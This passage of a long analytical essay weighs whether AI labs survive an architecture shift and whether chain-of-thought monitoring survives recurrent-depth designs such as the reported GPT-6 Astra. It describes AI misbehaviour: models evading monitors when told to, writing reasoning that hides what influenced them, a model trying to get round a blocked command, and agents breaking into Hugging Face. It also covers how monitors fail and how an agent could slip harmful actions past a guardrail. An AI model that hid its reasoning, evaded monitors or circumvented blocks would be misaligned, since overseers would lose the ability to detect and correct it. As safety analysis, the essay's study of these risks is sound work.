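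Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, tested this with 26 years of data on four industries that had each gone through a competence-destroying change. They expected the established firms as a group to do worse afterwards if entrants could get by with generic assets, and better if entrants needed specialised ones. The results broadly agreed. Electronic calculators hurt the established makers because they needed no servicing and any office-equipment shop could sell them, so the makers' service networks lost their value. In pharmaceuticals, by contrast, biotechnology firms needed partners, and the established drug companies formed alliances with them and shared in the profits.

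Teece adds, however, that complementary assets matter little while companies are still competing over which design is best. They become decisive once the industry has settled on a design and companies start to compete on price and volume. An AI entrant with a new design could therefore face no serious competition for a while, because the leaders' assets would start to matter only when everyone could see that the design worked.

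### What an AI lab owns besides its models

| Asset | Dependence on the transformer | Could an entrant get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Low, since most proposed designs run on the same processors | Yes, by renting, but large amounts are scarce |
| Training infrastructure | Moderate, since some software assumes attention | Slowly, or by hiring experienced engineers |
| Data | Low for text, though a system that learns from video needs other data | Public text easily, records of how people use a model much less so |
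| Customers | Very low | Slowly, though they can switch quickly |
| Cash | None | From investors, usually in smaller amounts |
| Staff | Moderate | Yes, with enough money or an attractive idea |

Most of these assets are generic by Teece's definition, which helps a leader because they keep their value when the design changes. But an entrant can also obtain generic assets without the leader's permission, and Rothaermel and Hill found that leaders tend to suffer in that situation. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI executives, was such an entrant. It caught up with money from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had their own reasons to support another strong developer.

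The leaders' best answer is that computing power is too scarce for the comparison to hold. Teece calls a necessary asset in fixed supply a bottleneck, and its owners do well even if the asset is generic. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that even Anthropic could run short of capacity and have to limit usage, delay new customers or pay more elsewhere. A start-up would have lower priority. In late 2025, Axios put the cost of training a frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars, with a billion expected, excluding failed attempts and the cost of serving customers.

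Scarcity can also make a leader slower to change. *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz) collects cases in which firms produced far below capacity while they switched to a new technology. The lost sales are part of the cost of switching, and that cost is higher for a firm that earns more from each sale. If Anthropic is short of chips, it can't serve paying customers with the chips it uses to test an unproven design, while a start-up with no customers would lose no sales by running the same test.

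Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, and that operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Rothaermel and Hill predicted that financial strength would help a leader most when its other assets are generic, because the leader then has little else to offer an entrant and may have to buy the entrant outright. Anthropic could afford to buy almost any start-up. But its cash covers only about a sixth of its computing commitments, while Google and Microsoft can draw on profits from their older businesses.

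The evidence conflicts on how firmly Anthropic's customers are tied to it. In June 2026 PitchBook gave the company 9.2 out of 10 for the quality of its revenue, partly because contracts hold business customers, whereas consumers stay from habit. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, concludes nearly the opposite from the prospectus, that customers can leave at any time while Anthropic must keep paying for computing power. His reading deserves more weight because he had the company's own disclosures. Customers who can leave freely are an asset only while the company's models are about as good as anyone's.

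### Trying the designs on the shelf

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the boldest version of this view in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He is answering people who think human-level AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm, so the fate of particular companies is a side issue for him. He argues that language models still improve with scale, and that the leading labs have no need to risk a different design while this continues. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion as the labs try the proposals they "already have lying around". He predicts that one of them will work, the labs will immediately give it all their computing power, and progress will resume from where it stopped. This would take less time than the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT because, he thinks, most of that time went into scaling up, which the labs have now done.

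The labs have candidates for the next architecture, such as Google's HOPE and text-diffusion model and Meta's V-JEPA 2. The labs are also less reluctant to experiment than Alexander assumes, which supports his conclusion. But nobody knows whether the right design is among these candidates, and most have been tested only at small scale.

His account of the five years omits later discoveries that the transformer needed to become what it is now. His own list of landmark discoveries dates reinforcement learning from human feedback to 2022 and the chain of thought to 2024, both well after the transformer. A new design might need equivalents, and more chips wouldn't automatically supply them. AI that helps with research could shorten the wait, but it would help entrants as well as leaders if entrants have access to similar models.

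The most doubtful premise is that scaling stalls first. Every lab would notice a stall at the same time, but the makers of 14-inch disk drives had no such warning. If transformers keep improving while another architecture improves faster, a lab that waits for a stall may switch too late. Alexander writes that "any frontier lab willing to bet on it" could scale a new design quickly, but Arrow and Christensen doubted that profitable companies would be willing to make such bets.

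Alexander also uses Lindy's law to estimate when a new design will arrive. Under this rule of thumb, something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In the law's usual mathematical form, the chance that it ends within the next x years is x / (t + x). The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 50% chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five.

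The same formula leaves a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, which Alexander doesn't mention. He treats the law as an upper bound because the number of AI researchers is growing fast, but his own list contains a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010. Someone who applied the law in 1976 would have expected the next advance around 1985. The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as an advance of that size. If chain of thought was as important as the transformer, the wait should be measured from 2024, and there is a 25% chance of another such advance within eight months. The law is a reasonable way to express ignorance, and it shows that a new design within a few years would be unsurprising, but it provides no information about who will find it.

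### Owning the assets and missing the change

The main objection to this argument is that assets don't help a company that, like Kasper, fails to see what is happening. Henderson, in *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, found that when innovations in Kasper's industry were incremental in economic terms, the leaders invested more than the entrants but got much less for it, because their skills were obsolete and they couldn't recognise or work with the changes that had made them so. This is a problem for Gilbert and Newbery's claim that the leader wins by spending more, since a leader willing to pay 8 for the new product may still fail to build it.

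Defenders of the leaders can reply that AI labs are much less isolated than Kasper was. Their researchers read the same papers as everyone else, move between companies and can try a rival's model the day it comes out. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* supports this reply by comparing two changes in cancer drugs, both of which made the skills of chemotherapy research obsolete. In the move to small-molecule targeted drugs, established companies could acquire all the new skills they needed, and they didn't fall behind the entrants. In the move to large-molecule drugs, they couldn't acquire one necessary skill, and they fell behind the entrants that had it but kept up with the rest.

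Today's leaders could probably learn the skills behind a new AI design, unless the company that found it kept it secret. Google published the transformer, so every competitor could read how it worked. Anthropic kept most of its capabilities research unpublished, and a start-up with a better design would have an even stronger reason for secrecy. Rivals would then see what the model could do but wouldn't know how the design made that possible.

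Leaders can't count on hiring the experts they would need, because some of them, such as Sutskever, LeCun and Tworek, recently left leading companies. Leaders can still regain some of that knowledge through partnerships. When LeCun left Meta, for example, it said it planned to work with his new company. But a company also has to know whom to hire, and Kasper's engineers would have hired more experts on contact aligners, the technology they already knew.

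Customers may be the leaders' best protection against wrongly dismissing a new design. A business that buys AI by the month can compare two models in an afternoon and move its work, whereas disk-drive makers lost their market over years. A leader would see the shift in its sales figures even if its researchers had dismissed the new design. It would then have to catch up, and the harm from a delay of some months would depend on how fast the entrant improved in the meantime.

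## The case that the companies survive but their safety methods do not

A leading developer that catches up with a better design can keep its customers, but its safety methods may not work on the new design. On this view, every large developer could stay commercially healthy through the next architecture shift and still find its models harder to oversee. Safety researchers currently worry most about recurrent depth, which OpenAI reportedly used in GPT-6 Astra, because it could leave overseers with less written reasoning to read.

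### Why a looped model can write less

A looped transformer can reuse all of its layers, as Nanbeige4.2-3B does, or only some of them. Huginn, an academic model, reuses only its middle layers. Its opening layers turn the token into a list of numbers. The middle block combines that list with a working state, which starts out random, to produce an updated state. The block then runs again on the updated state, using the same list each time so the input still affects later passes. After the last pass, closing layers convert the state into probabilities for the next token.

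If a network has 40 layers with a billion parameters each and runs every layer twice, each token gets 80 layers of computation, but the developer still stores only 40 billion parameters.

The extra depth matters because a layer can build only on what earlier layers have computed. Suppose, as a simplification, that each step of a problem takes eight layers and the model has to take 20 steps in order. When it runs out of layers, it has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there.

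| Passes | Layers per token | Steps per token | Notes before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 160 | 20 | 0 |

An overseer can read three intermediate results when the model uses one pass, but none when it uses four, although the reasoning is the same. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, and they often write notes they don't strictly need.

### The Astra episode

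On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. The report's source was an unnamed person "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning that a model does internally, in a form people can't reliably read.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had just led an investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that July. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*, he wrote that the investigation would have been "greatly undermined" without chains of thought to read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI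 researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded by swearing. Steven Adler, also a former OpenAI researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model, and that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He also conceded that this monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons he said were unrelated to architecture. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had helped write a 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

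OpenAI's position on the report is less clear. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) notes that the company disputes it, and Pachocki called the reporting confused. But he didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post. Kahn's *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (2026) treats the looping as fact and reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. Astra therefore probably loops a small number of times. OpenAI has officially acknowledged only the limit on depth and, two days after the report, a fall in monitorability.

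### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It acknowledged a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the tests behind this finding, Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had changed Astra's answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. The monitor lost marks for missing misbehaviour and for false alarms.

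When given only the chain of thought, the monitor did worse on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. It also did worse when given everything, but better when given only actions and outputs. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, that left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed at longer lengths, but a few tests were exceptions. On some health questions, for example, the planted information shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

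OpenAI also tested how well Astra could control its reasoning by telling it, for example, to avoid certain words or write only in lowercase. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead an overseer. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, although it seemed unable to hide reasoning that a task required.

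OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the increase in control. It found that the increase accompanied a growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. But looping should increase this same ability, so architecture could have contributed indirectly, although better training could also explain the whole change.

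The company justified the release on the grounds that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. The monitor relied on the chain of thought, so part of the drop could be due to Astra writing down less that looks bad. But Astra also did better on tests that judged actions. After an automatic reviewer blocked a command, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. The improvement is probably real, but further improvements will be harder to measure as the chain of thought weakens. OpenAI expects that a few more declines of this size would leave it much less able to detect many kinds of misbehaviour with its current monitoring. It promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit", but gave no figure.

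### Why rivals might follow

Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If OpenAI gains from recurrent depth, other companies may adopt it and take it further, until nobody can read their models' reasoning.

Kahn says the commercial attraction of looped models is lower cost. A looped model saves memory, but the second pass adds computation to each token, so it saves computation overall only if it writes fewer tokens. Suppose a 40-layer model needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem, or 120,000 layer computations. If its layers run twice per token, it might need only 1,000 tokens, or 80,000 layer computations. The company then saves a third of the computing cost, entirely by producing less of the text that overseers read.

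Competition could spread the practice of giving up readable reasoning. Suppose two companies each make a profit of 10 while both keep their models' reasoning readable. If only one gives this up, it can undercut its rival. If both do, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, and each company's profit returns to 10.

| The company's profit | Rival keeps readable reasoning | Rival gives it up |
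|---|---|---|
| Company keeps it | 10 | 6 |
| Company gives it up | 13 | 10 |

A company that cares only about profit gives up readable reasoning whatever its rival does. Two such companies would both drop it and earn what they earned before, but without the safeguard. Suppose instead that a safety-focused developer values readable reasoning as much as v in profit. While its rival keeps the safeguard, the developer does too if v is above 3. Once the rival has dropped it, the developer keeps it only if v is above 4. A developer with a v of 3.5 would therefore keep readable reasoning indefinitely if all its competitors did, but would drop it as soon as one of them did. This is why Greenblatt and others care so much about the first company to drop it.

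A mistaken belief that a rival has switched would have the same effect. Pachocki later said that he wanted to avoid a race into unmonitorability set off by confused reporting. In Gilbert and Newbery's auction for a patent, the threat of an entrant made the leader adopt new technology sooner, which was good for the leader. Here, the same pressure could make a leading AI developer drop a safeguard sooner.

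Looping makes such a race easier because developers can easily adjust the number of passes. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a developer who wants a deeper conventional model has to spend compute on the extra layers throughout pretraining. A looped model can do most of its training with few passes and run with more afterwards, as Huginn did. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it has trained Astra to use many passes and then restricted it to a few, but if it has, it could lift the restriction with very little effort.

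The evidence so far suggests that increasing the number of passes isn't worthwhile. According to a literature survey that the post's author had an Anthropic model write, the number of passes has fallen as looped models have grown. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 passes during training. Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest published looped model at 20 billion parameters, uses two. In one set of experiments on small models, performance began to degrade somewhere between three and six passes and collapsed at nine, although a modified design could train with twelve. If frontier models behave similarly, competition might not push developers past a few passes. But none of these models is close to the size of Astra, and a company that found a way to make 50 passes worthwhile would have good commercial reasons not to publish it.

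### Whether looping hides anything

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Raschka doubts that looping is to blame for hidden reasoning. He likens it to building a larger model, and neither stops a model from writing out its reasoning. As 机器之心 summarises his argument in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less of its reasoning. Luna, a smaller model in the GPT-5.6 family, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody complains that Sol is less interpretable.

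Most of the decline OpenAI measured came from shorter reasoning. Raschka and Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attribute this to rising capability, but the measurements are equally consistent with looping having shortened the reasoning. Only a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without loops could separate the two explanations.

If Raschka's explanation is right, any sufficiently capable model will write less, with or without recurrent depth, so developers would lose monitoring as a safeguard even if they never changed the architecture. Pachocki apparently expects something like that, since Axios reports that he told reporters models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. The competitive argument would still apply, because companies compete on capability even more than on cost.

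### How much hidden depth is too much

Pachocki accepts that hidden computation can threaten monitoring, but argues that Astra doesn't have enough of it to matter. He is right that depth is a better measure than the presence of a loop, since a conventional model with more layers can do just as much hidden computation. His choice of comparison is less helpful, because whether monitoring got harder in September depends on how Astra compares with Sol, and OpenAI hasn't published the depth of either. *How concerned should we be* guesses that a single pass through Astra is shallower than GPT-4 and that the model makes three or four passes.

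Researchers disagree widely about where the danger begins. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, has suggested that a model still relies mainly on text if it does fewer than 100,000 operations in sequence between pieces of text. GPT-3 does about 400 per token, so it would need 250 passes to reach that limit, and Astra would be nowhere near it. Geoffrey Irving considers this limit far too generous. Experiments on models that answer without written reasoning support him to some extent. They suggest that increasing the number of layers by a factor of 1.3 doubles the length of task a model can do. Doubling the depth would then multiply it by about six, since

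2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2

The researchers who ran those experiments aren't confident in the 1.3 figure, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Evading a monitor may also need much more depth than solving an ordinary task. Joey Yudelson estimates that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in one sabotage test. On that estimate, a twofold increase in depth is a modest risk.

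A count of passes per token may understate how much hidden reasoning a model can do. In an ordinary transformer, each layer can look back only at what the same layer computed for earlier tokens, so hidden information moves up through the network until it runs out of layers. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* warns that the way some looped designs store keys and values may remove this limit. If an early pass on one token can read what a late pass produced for the previous token, hidden reasoning can continue from token to token without the model writing it down. Two passes per token could then add up to a great deal of hidden reasoning over a thousand tokens. It isn't public whether Astra works this way.

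Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure that developers could use when deciding which models to train. It estimates the longest sequence of reasoning an architecture allows without passing through readable language. Redwood thinks the measure separates today's models, and even much larger versions of them, from designs that carry hidden state through a whole document. A model with two or three bounded passes would probably fall on the same side as today's models.

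*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, another LessWrong post, argues for a simpler rule that counts any recurrence outside natural language as neuralese. Companies couldn't stretch this rule a little with each new model, and in the example of the two companies, it would make a defection obvious. But it would forbid running a 20-layer model twice while allowing a 100-layer model that can do far more hidden reasoning. A depth limit targets the danger better, but someone has to verify the depth, and outsiders currently have only Pachocki's word for Astra's depth.

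### If the safeguard was always fragile

Joshua Achiam, who has led work on mission alignment at OpenAI, argues that the chain of thought was always too fragile to be a last line of defence. If that is right, a developer that gives it up loses less than Greenblatt fears, and an industry that treats it as indispensable may neglect sturdier protections. A harsher passage, which readers discussed under *How concerned should we be*, calls organising everyone around so brittle a technique "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety".

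The Hugging Face break-in is evidence for both sides. Investigators needed the chains of thought to work out what had happened, and they would still be useful for this even if a clever model could fool a monitor. But readable reasoning didn't prevent the break-in, because nobody was reading it. In an exchange quoted in the same discussion, Korbak acknowledged that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring such runs at the time because it had considered its sandboxing good enough.

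Achiam's argument is a good reason to build other defences. OpenAI draws the same conclusion and is studying ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. But the argument does not justify letting the existing defence weaken before the others are ready. Gizmodo reports that Korbak, who works on the problem, said monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

### What other developers have done

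Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have promised publicly to avoid looped designs, and neither has confirmed using one in a flagship model.

Google has studied looped models. In its Mixture-of-Recursions design, a router sets how many passes each token gets, so that hard tokens receive more computation than easy ones. In April 2026 Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu of Google DeepMind argued in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that a network which only passes information upward is bad at tracking a changing situation, because every update pushes its record of the situation into a higher layer until no layers are left. The paper shows that researchers at a leading company see recurrence as a solution to a real weakness in performance, though it is not evidence that Google's Gemini models are looped.

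Chinese developers adopted looping earlier and more openly. ByteDance built Ouro, and Nanbeige4.2-3B, which Raschka considers the first notable looped model with downloadable weights, came out about two months before the Astra report. OpenAI therefore didn't introduce the technique, though a flagship model is a far more influential example than a three-billion-parameter one.

Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that an open-source project published a reconstruction of the model as a looped transformer. The project relied on published research and had no access to the model, so the reconstruction is only a guess.

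On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). This is Anthropic's clearest recent act of restraint, and it looks like what a company with a high v would do in the example above, since it shows a willingness to give up revenue while rivals keep selling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". But the pause doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular architecture, and the company could still train a less readable model for its own use.

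## The case that safety practice will move to the new design, or improve with it

If architectures shift, the founders of a new company may bring safety practices with them, and some researchers propose new designs because they think these would be safer than today's language models. People who worry about a shift may therefore be wrong to assume, as they often do, that a newcomer would lack the leaders' safety practices or that the new design would be harder to oversee.

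### How practices reach a new company

New AI companies are often started by people who learned the work at older ones. Sutskever co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people before he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI. These founders know which tests a large developer runs and how its models have gone wrong.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants more safety-focused researchers to move. His *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) addresses the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. If many of them followed his advice, safety practices would spread to more places, but the leading companies would lose some of the staff most likely to insist on those practices.

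Publications reach companies that hire nobody from the leading developers. DeepSeek trained R1 on preferences for helpful and harmless answers, much as OpenAI's researchers had described doing in 2022. That practice also made models more useful, which gave every developer a reason to copy it. Developers have no such reason to copy a promise to hold back a dangerous model, and even the companies that made such promises have weakened them, as the Future of Life Institute's panel complained.

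Customers and investors can demand safety too. A bank that lets an AI agent into its systems wants assurance that the agent won't leak data or delete files. But customers mostly ask for protection from harms they would suffer themselves, and a catastrophe would mostly harm people who have no contract with the developer.

### Safe Superintelligence

SSI is the best test of this view because it might produce a new design and gives safety as its reason for existing. Its founding statement promises to make AI more capable as quickly as possible, but with safety that "always remains ahead". The company planned a "straight shot" at superintelligence, with no other products along the way, so that short-term commercial pressure wouldn't affect its decisions. Sutskever has made at least one choice consistent with this. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he had refused an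 offer from Meta to buy the company while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation.

In the same interview, he said the straight shot was now only a "maybe". He still thought staying out of the market spares a company some difficult trade-offs, but he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because people can't imagine powerful AI until they see it. He proposed aiming for an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so this goal might not keep people in control. Sutskever conceded it might not be the best criterion. He also said people might not like the results if a very powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal.

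Sutskever suspects that alignment is difficult because a model's grasp of human values is fragile, and so is its ability to act on them. Both could be examples of the poor generalisation that he thinks limits current models. If so, a design that generalised as well as people do would be safer as well as more capable. This is plausible for mistakes about what people want, but less convincing for a system that understands human values perfectly well and isn't motivated by them. Sutskever said he had opinions about how to achieve human-like learning, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

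SSI has published almost nothing that would help outsiders judge. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), the company released no research in its first two years, and for a long time its website held only a short mission statement and a link for job applicants. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it had invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research", and that NVIDIA's new chips would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. An investor with that access could in principle check the safety work, but the announcement describes no safety test or result, and NVIDIA profits when SSI buys more chips.

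Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that SSI has raised $7 billion and has more than 50 employees. It also reports that some investors are believed to be pressing for progress towards a product, the kind of pressure the company was set up to avoid. One investor expected the first model around the end of August, but no public launch appears to have followed.

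SSI hasn't said how it measures safety or capability, so outsiders can't check whether safety is "ahead" there. It is also unclear who could stop a release or whether independent testers have seen a model. OpenAI's safety report on Astra contained bad news, but it at least gave figures that critics could debate.

Continual learning would make a model's safety harder to check. Sutskever compared the system he has in mind to a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it. Globes reports speculation that SSI's model updates its own weights as it reads. If so, a test before release would apply only to the model as it was when tested, and the developer would have to keep testing it or restrict what it could learn. Experts cited by Globes think SSI may have stopped such updates from weakening a model's safety restraints, but this is still rumour.

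In response to worries about any one company, Sutskever argues that all of them will eventually agree on how to align AI. He predicts that developers will become "much more paranoid" once AI starts to feel powerful, and he described early safety cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic as a first step. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 fits his prediction, but the weakened pledges are evidence against it. Agreeing on a goal would also help little if only one company knew how to reach it. If SSI found a single method that made models both more capable and better aligned, it would give up its main commercial advantage by publishing it.

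### A network that may be easier to read

The start-up Pathway proposes a network, called the Dragon Hatchling or BDH, that it says is easier to interpret. The design is loosely modelled on the brain. Artificial neurons pass signals to each other, and the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. These connections act as the model's working memory. Only about one neuron in twenty is active at a time, and activity is never negative.

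Ordinary networks often spread an idea over many numbers, each of which also contributes to other ideas. A researcher can more easily guess what a neuron represents if it activates only for a few related inputs. BDH also keeps its memory in individual connections, so a researcher can watch which ones strengthen as it reads. Kosowski and colleagues at Pathway reported in *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) that single connections responded to particular concepts, such as currencies or countries. They also found that their models, which had up to about a billion parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at the same size.

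These examples show that parts of a small model are readable, but explaining why a large one made a decision would take much more. A network with a million neurons would still have about 50,000 active at once, and a dangerous plan could involve thousands of them in combinations nobody has labelled. Pathway replies that the network follows the same local rules at every size, so a theory based on small models might predict how large ones behave. Nobody has tested this on a frontier-sized model. The model that Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, discussed in Lorica's *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026) has 150 million parameters.

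Stamirowska also told Lorica that "verbalizing things in chain of thought is not the optimal way to do reasoning". Pathway wants its models to reason internally, which is what alarmed researchers about Astra. BDH might be easier to inspect internally than a transformer but still harder to oversee, because anyone can read a written chain of thought, while reading a network's internal activity takes experts and special tools.

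### Plans with built-in guardrails

LeCun's proposal, which he calls objective-driven AI, relies on controlling what a system is allowed to choose. He set out the basic design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The system estimates the state of its surroundings and considers possible sequences of actions. A world model, which is a network trained to predict what happens next, predicts the result of each sequence. The system then scores these results and carries out the sequence with the lowest score. The score combines the result's distance from the task's goal with guardrails, which are penalties for things the system must avoid.

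Suppose a household robot carrying a hot kettle minimizes the time taken in seconds plus 200 times the chance of bumping into someone.

| Route | Time | Real chance of a collision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the kitchen | 10 seconds | 5% | 20 |
| Round the kitchen | 15 seconds | 0% | 15 |

A robot whose planner penalizes unsafe routes will go around a hazard. It checks this guardrail every time it plans, and no user instruction can remove the penalty, provided the engineers have put it out of reach. A language model instead learns during training to refuse harmful requests, and a cleverly worded prompt can sometimes get it to comply.

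But the guardrail depends on accurate predictions. If the world model wrongly puts the chance of a collision at 1%, the kitchen route gets an estimated cost of 12 and the robot takes it. An absolute ban on collisions would have the same weakness, because the robot can reject only the collisions it predicts. The guardrail may also be incomplete. If it covers people but not dogs, the robot will go through a kitchen with a dog in it. A planner searches for the lowest-cost option, so the better it searches, the more likely it is to find any gap in its objectives.

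LeCun replies that engineers can make such a system safe gradually, as they did with jet engines, by testing it and adding guardrails when it fails. He also points out that societies have long written laws to steer people whose aims they can't fully control. This answer is reasonable for a kitchen robot, but it works less well for a system powerful enough that its first serious failure is a catastrophe. Lawmakers have also never had to deal with someone much cleverer than everyone else.

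Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a limited demonstration of this kind of planning. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it received a picture of the desired result, tried out movements in its world model and chose those predicted to come closest to the picture. It put a cup in the right place in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. The researchers capped how far the arm could move in one step, but they didn't test whether guardrails would hold against a strong planner. A rule such as "don't hurt anyone" would be much harder to implement than a cap on movement, because another learned network would have to recognise harm in the system's internal representations.

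### A predictor without goals

Bengio takes the opposite approach to LeCun by trying to build a system that has no goals. He launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training an assistant to please people teaches it to care about the effects of its answers, which can lead to flattery and to goals nobody intended. Scientist AI instead centres on a Predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true and is never trained to act.

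The Predictor's training differs from a language model's in two important ways. The first is how it treats text written by people. If a web page says that a herb cures diabetes, a language model learns to produce similar sentences. The Predictor's training data record only that someone made the claim, and the Predictor has to find the best explanation for it, which might be that the herb works or that the writer sells it. LawZero says this lets the Predictor learn from people's writing without absorbing their goals and biases as facts.

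The other difference is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a prediction for what it causes. Suppose a predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it says 50%, half of such banks fail. If it says 95%, depositors panic and 95% fail. Both forecasts are accurate, but a common scoring rule, the squared error, gives an average error of p(1 − p) for an accurate forecast of p:

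0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

A predictor trained on what happened after it published its predictions would therefore score better by causing panics, even though nobody had told it to harm banks. LawZero's training scheme removes this incentive by giving no credit for outcomes that the prediction itself caused.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by researchers from LawZero and several universities, develops this into a formal argument. The Predictor is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that someone would hold after weighing all the data correctly. The researchers argue that the constraints that make it accurate also penalize coordinated deception. If they are right, a developer wouldn't have to give up accuracy to get safety, and competition would give developers much less reason to drop this safeguard than to drop readable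 reasoning. But the argument relies on training getting close enough to the ideal, and a large network could be accurate on average but badly wrong about rare, dangerous situations. LawZero has yet to show that its theoretical case holds in a frontier-sized model, and training one could cost several times LawZero's launch funding.

Turning the Predictor into an agent would be easy. A short program could list a hundred possible actions, query the Predictor for the one most likely to make the program's owner rich, carry it out and repeat. The paper accepts that its guarantees don't rule out using the Predictor as part of an agent. They are meant to prevent the Predictor from developing goals of its own. That would still be valuable, because any goals in the system would be ones somebody had deliberately put there. But it wouldn't protect anyone from an owner who had bad goals or stated a good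 one carelessly.

LawZero's immediate plan is to use the Predictor as a guardrail for other companies' models, The Logic reports. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely consequences, and the installation goes ahead only if the predicted risks are below preset limits.

An agent that keeps trying could still get a harmful proposal past the Predictor. If the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 1,000, an agent that submits 1,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. *AI Safety* recommends adding controls that are partly independent of the Predictor. If a second, fully independent check missed one harmful proposal in 100, the agent's chance would fall to about 1%. Real checks would probably miss some of the same proposals, so the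 improvement would be smaller.

LawZero doesn't have to overtake other AI developers for this to work. The Logic reports that LawZero hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, and might eventually have a complete model of its own. Because the Predictor evaluates the proposed action and not the network that proposed it, a leading developer could keep the same guardrail when it changed architectures, as long as the new system's actions still passed through a point where they could be blocked.

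## How leaders fared in earlier technology shifts

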